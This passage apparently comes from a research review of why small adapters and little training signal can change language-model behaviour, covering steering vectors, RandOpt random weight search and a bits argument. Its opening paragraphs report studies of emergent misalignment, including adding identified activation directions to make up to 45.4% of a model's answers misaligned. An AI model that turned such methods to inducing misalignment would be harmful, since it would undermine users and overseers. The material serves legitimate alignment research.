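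Nadaf then tested whether the directions cause the behaviour. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model, with no training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it didn't separate the broad misalignment from that narrow behaviour. All the results come from a single model.

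The size and stability of emergent misalignment remain uncertain. Rao and colleagues first found that 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and make the model resist further bad training, but the resistance disappeared when they made the good and bad answers similar in length. They also could not consistently reproduce the sudden turn in the adapter's direction that Turner and colleagues had linked to the change in behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but notes that the measured rate shifts when a different judge scores the same answers, and that researchers still disagree about why the training affects behaviour so broadly. These doubts don't support the idea that small adapters need scalar rewards, because any broad change caused by supervised training through a rank-1 adapter would disprove it.

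Supervised training also works with small adapters on ordinary tasks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained steering vectors by supervised fine-tuning instead of with rewards, using one vector per layer that stays the same for every input. These are the averages over 17 tasks and 18 models:

| What the researchers trained | Average accuracy |
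|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% |
| One vector per layer | 74.6% |
| Rank-8 LoRA adapter | 74.5% |
| All weights | 71.8% |

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors had about 40,000 parameters and the rank-8 adapter 9.2 million. Raising the adapter's rank from 1 to 64 changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. The lower score for full fine-tuning may reflect the settings the researchers used, so it doesn't show that changing fewer parameters is better in itself.

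A fixed vector can improve answers to thousands of different questions because the frozen model still does all the computation that depends on the question. The vector only changes how the model does it. The vectors could also store some new information, since they matched LoRA at learning an arbitrary table of word pairs. But most of the tasks tested reasoning and knowledge that the model may already have had.

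### Random search around the pretrained weights

Another possible explanation is that many useful variants of a model lie close to its pretrained weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola of MIT tested this without using gradients, by adding random noise to every weight of a model and measuring its accuracy. They defined the density of solutions as the share of random changes that raise accuracy by at least a chosen amount. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, this density rose steadily with model size.

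Density has a direct interpretation in bits. If a fraction δ of random changes is good enough, a list of about 1/δ of them will usually include a good one, and it takes about

log₂(1/δ)

bits to say which one it is. At a density of one in 1,000, that is 10 bits, even though every weight has changed.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It tries up to several thousand random weight changes, keeps the best 50 and chooses each answer by a vote among the resulting models. Recording which 50 of 5,000 changes were kept takes about 400 bits. With the same training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry.

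Voting gives RandOpt a large advantage. Its single best variant did much worse than the group of 50. The other methods also improved when they voted over 50 answers, with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies reaching about 79% on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. Later, *Iterative RandOpt* (Gan and Isola, 2026) trained one model on the answers of the best variants, searched again around that model, and repeated this. After four rounds, a single OLMo-3 model with 7 billion weights scored 92.9% on GSM8K, ahead of the three other methods with the same computation. This version also learns from full written solutions, so its success no longer comes from random search alone.

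Much of the improvement also comes from better formatting. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, RandOpt gained 19.0 points by putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 points by solving problems the original model had got wrong. Most of the useful variants improved only some tasks, and they often made others worse. RandOpt barely helped a model with half a billion weights, and it failed on one that had not been pretrained.

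To find the cause, Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue simple curves. Random changes to an untrained network were useless. Random changes to a network trained on many kinds of curve produced a variety of plausible continuations, some of which fitted the test curve well. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so random changes had nothing to improve. Varied pretraining therefore seems to be the reason a small change in weights can produce useful alternatives.

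The "nearby" variants in the density measurements are much farther from the original model than the result of reinforcement fine-tuning is. The noise in those measurements had a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight. If a typical weight is about 0.02 in size, this moves the model by about a quarter of the length of its weight vector, at least 150 times as far as the reinforcement updates that Shiromani measured. Random changes have to be large because their effects mostly cancel, as in the yes-or-no example. A high density of useful variants therefore helps explain why many training methods succeed, but for reinforcement fine-tuning to work over such a short distance, there must also be a direction in which the effects of small changes to individual weights add up.

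Random search also hasn't yet explained emergent misalignment. Gan and Isola suggest that there may be many nearby variants with different personalities as well as skills, but they didn't test for harmful ones. Nadaf's experiments are more direct evidence about emergent misalignment because they identify particular directions and show the effect of removing or adding them.

### What is left for the bits argument?

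The pretrained model determines how many bits it takes to specify a new behaviour, while the training signal determines how many are available for learning it. Schulman's argument limits only the available bits, and only when the signal is a reward. Whatever the signal, if the behaviour takes far fewer bits to specify than are available, an adapter much smaller than the available bits would suggest can be enough. This appears to be true of both the misaligned adapters and the 13-parameter ones.

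Rewards worked better than written solutions when the adapter had only 13 parameters, so the kind of signal could still affect how well training uses a very small adapter. But a limit on the total number of reward bits doesn't explain the difference, because both signals supplied far more bits than the adapter could hold.

The limit matters most when a task requires information that the model doesn't have. A model that has to learn a random eight-digit code has a one in 100 million chance of guessing it, so a right-or-wrong reward carries about 0.0000003 bits on average. A thousand attempts would supply less than a thousandth of a bit, while a single written example would supply all 27 bits of the code. This is consistent with GRPO failing to learn the codes that Tan and colleagues planted in their training questions.
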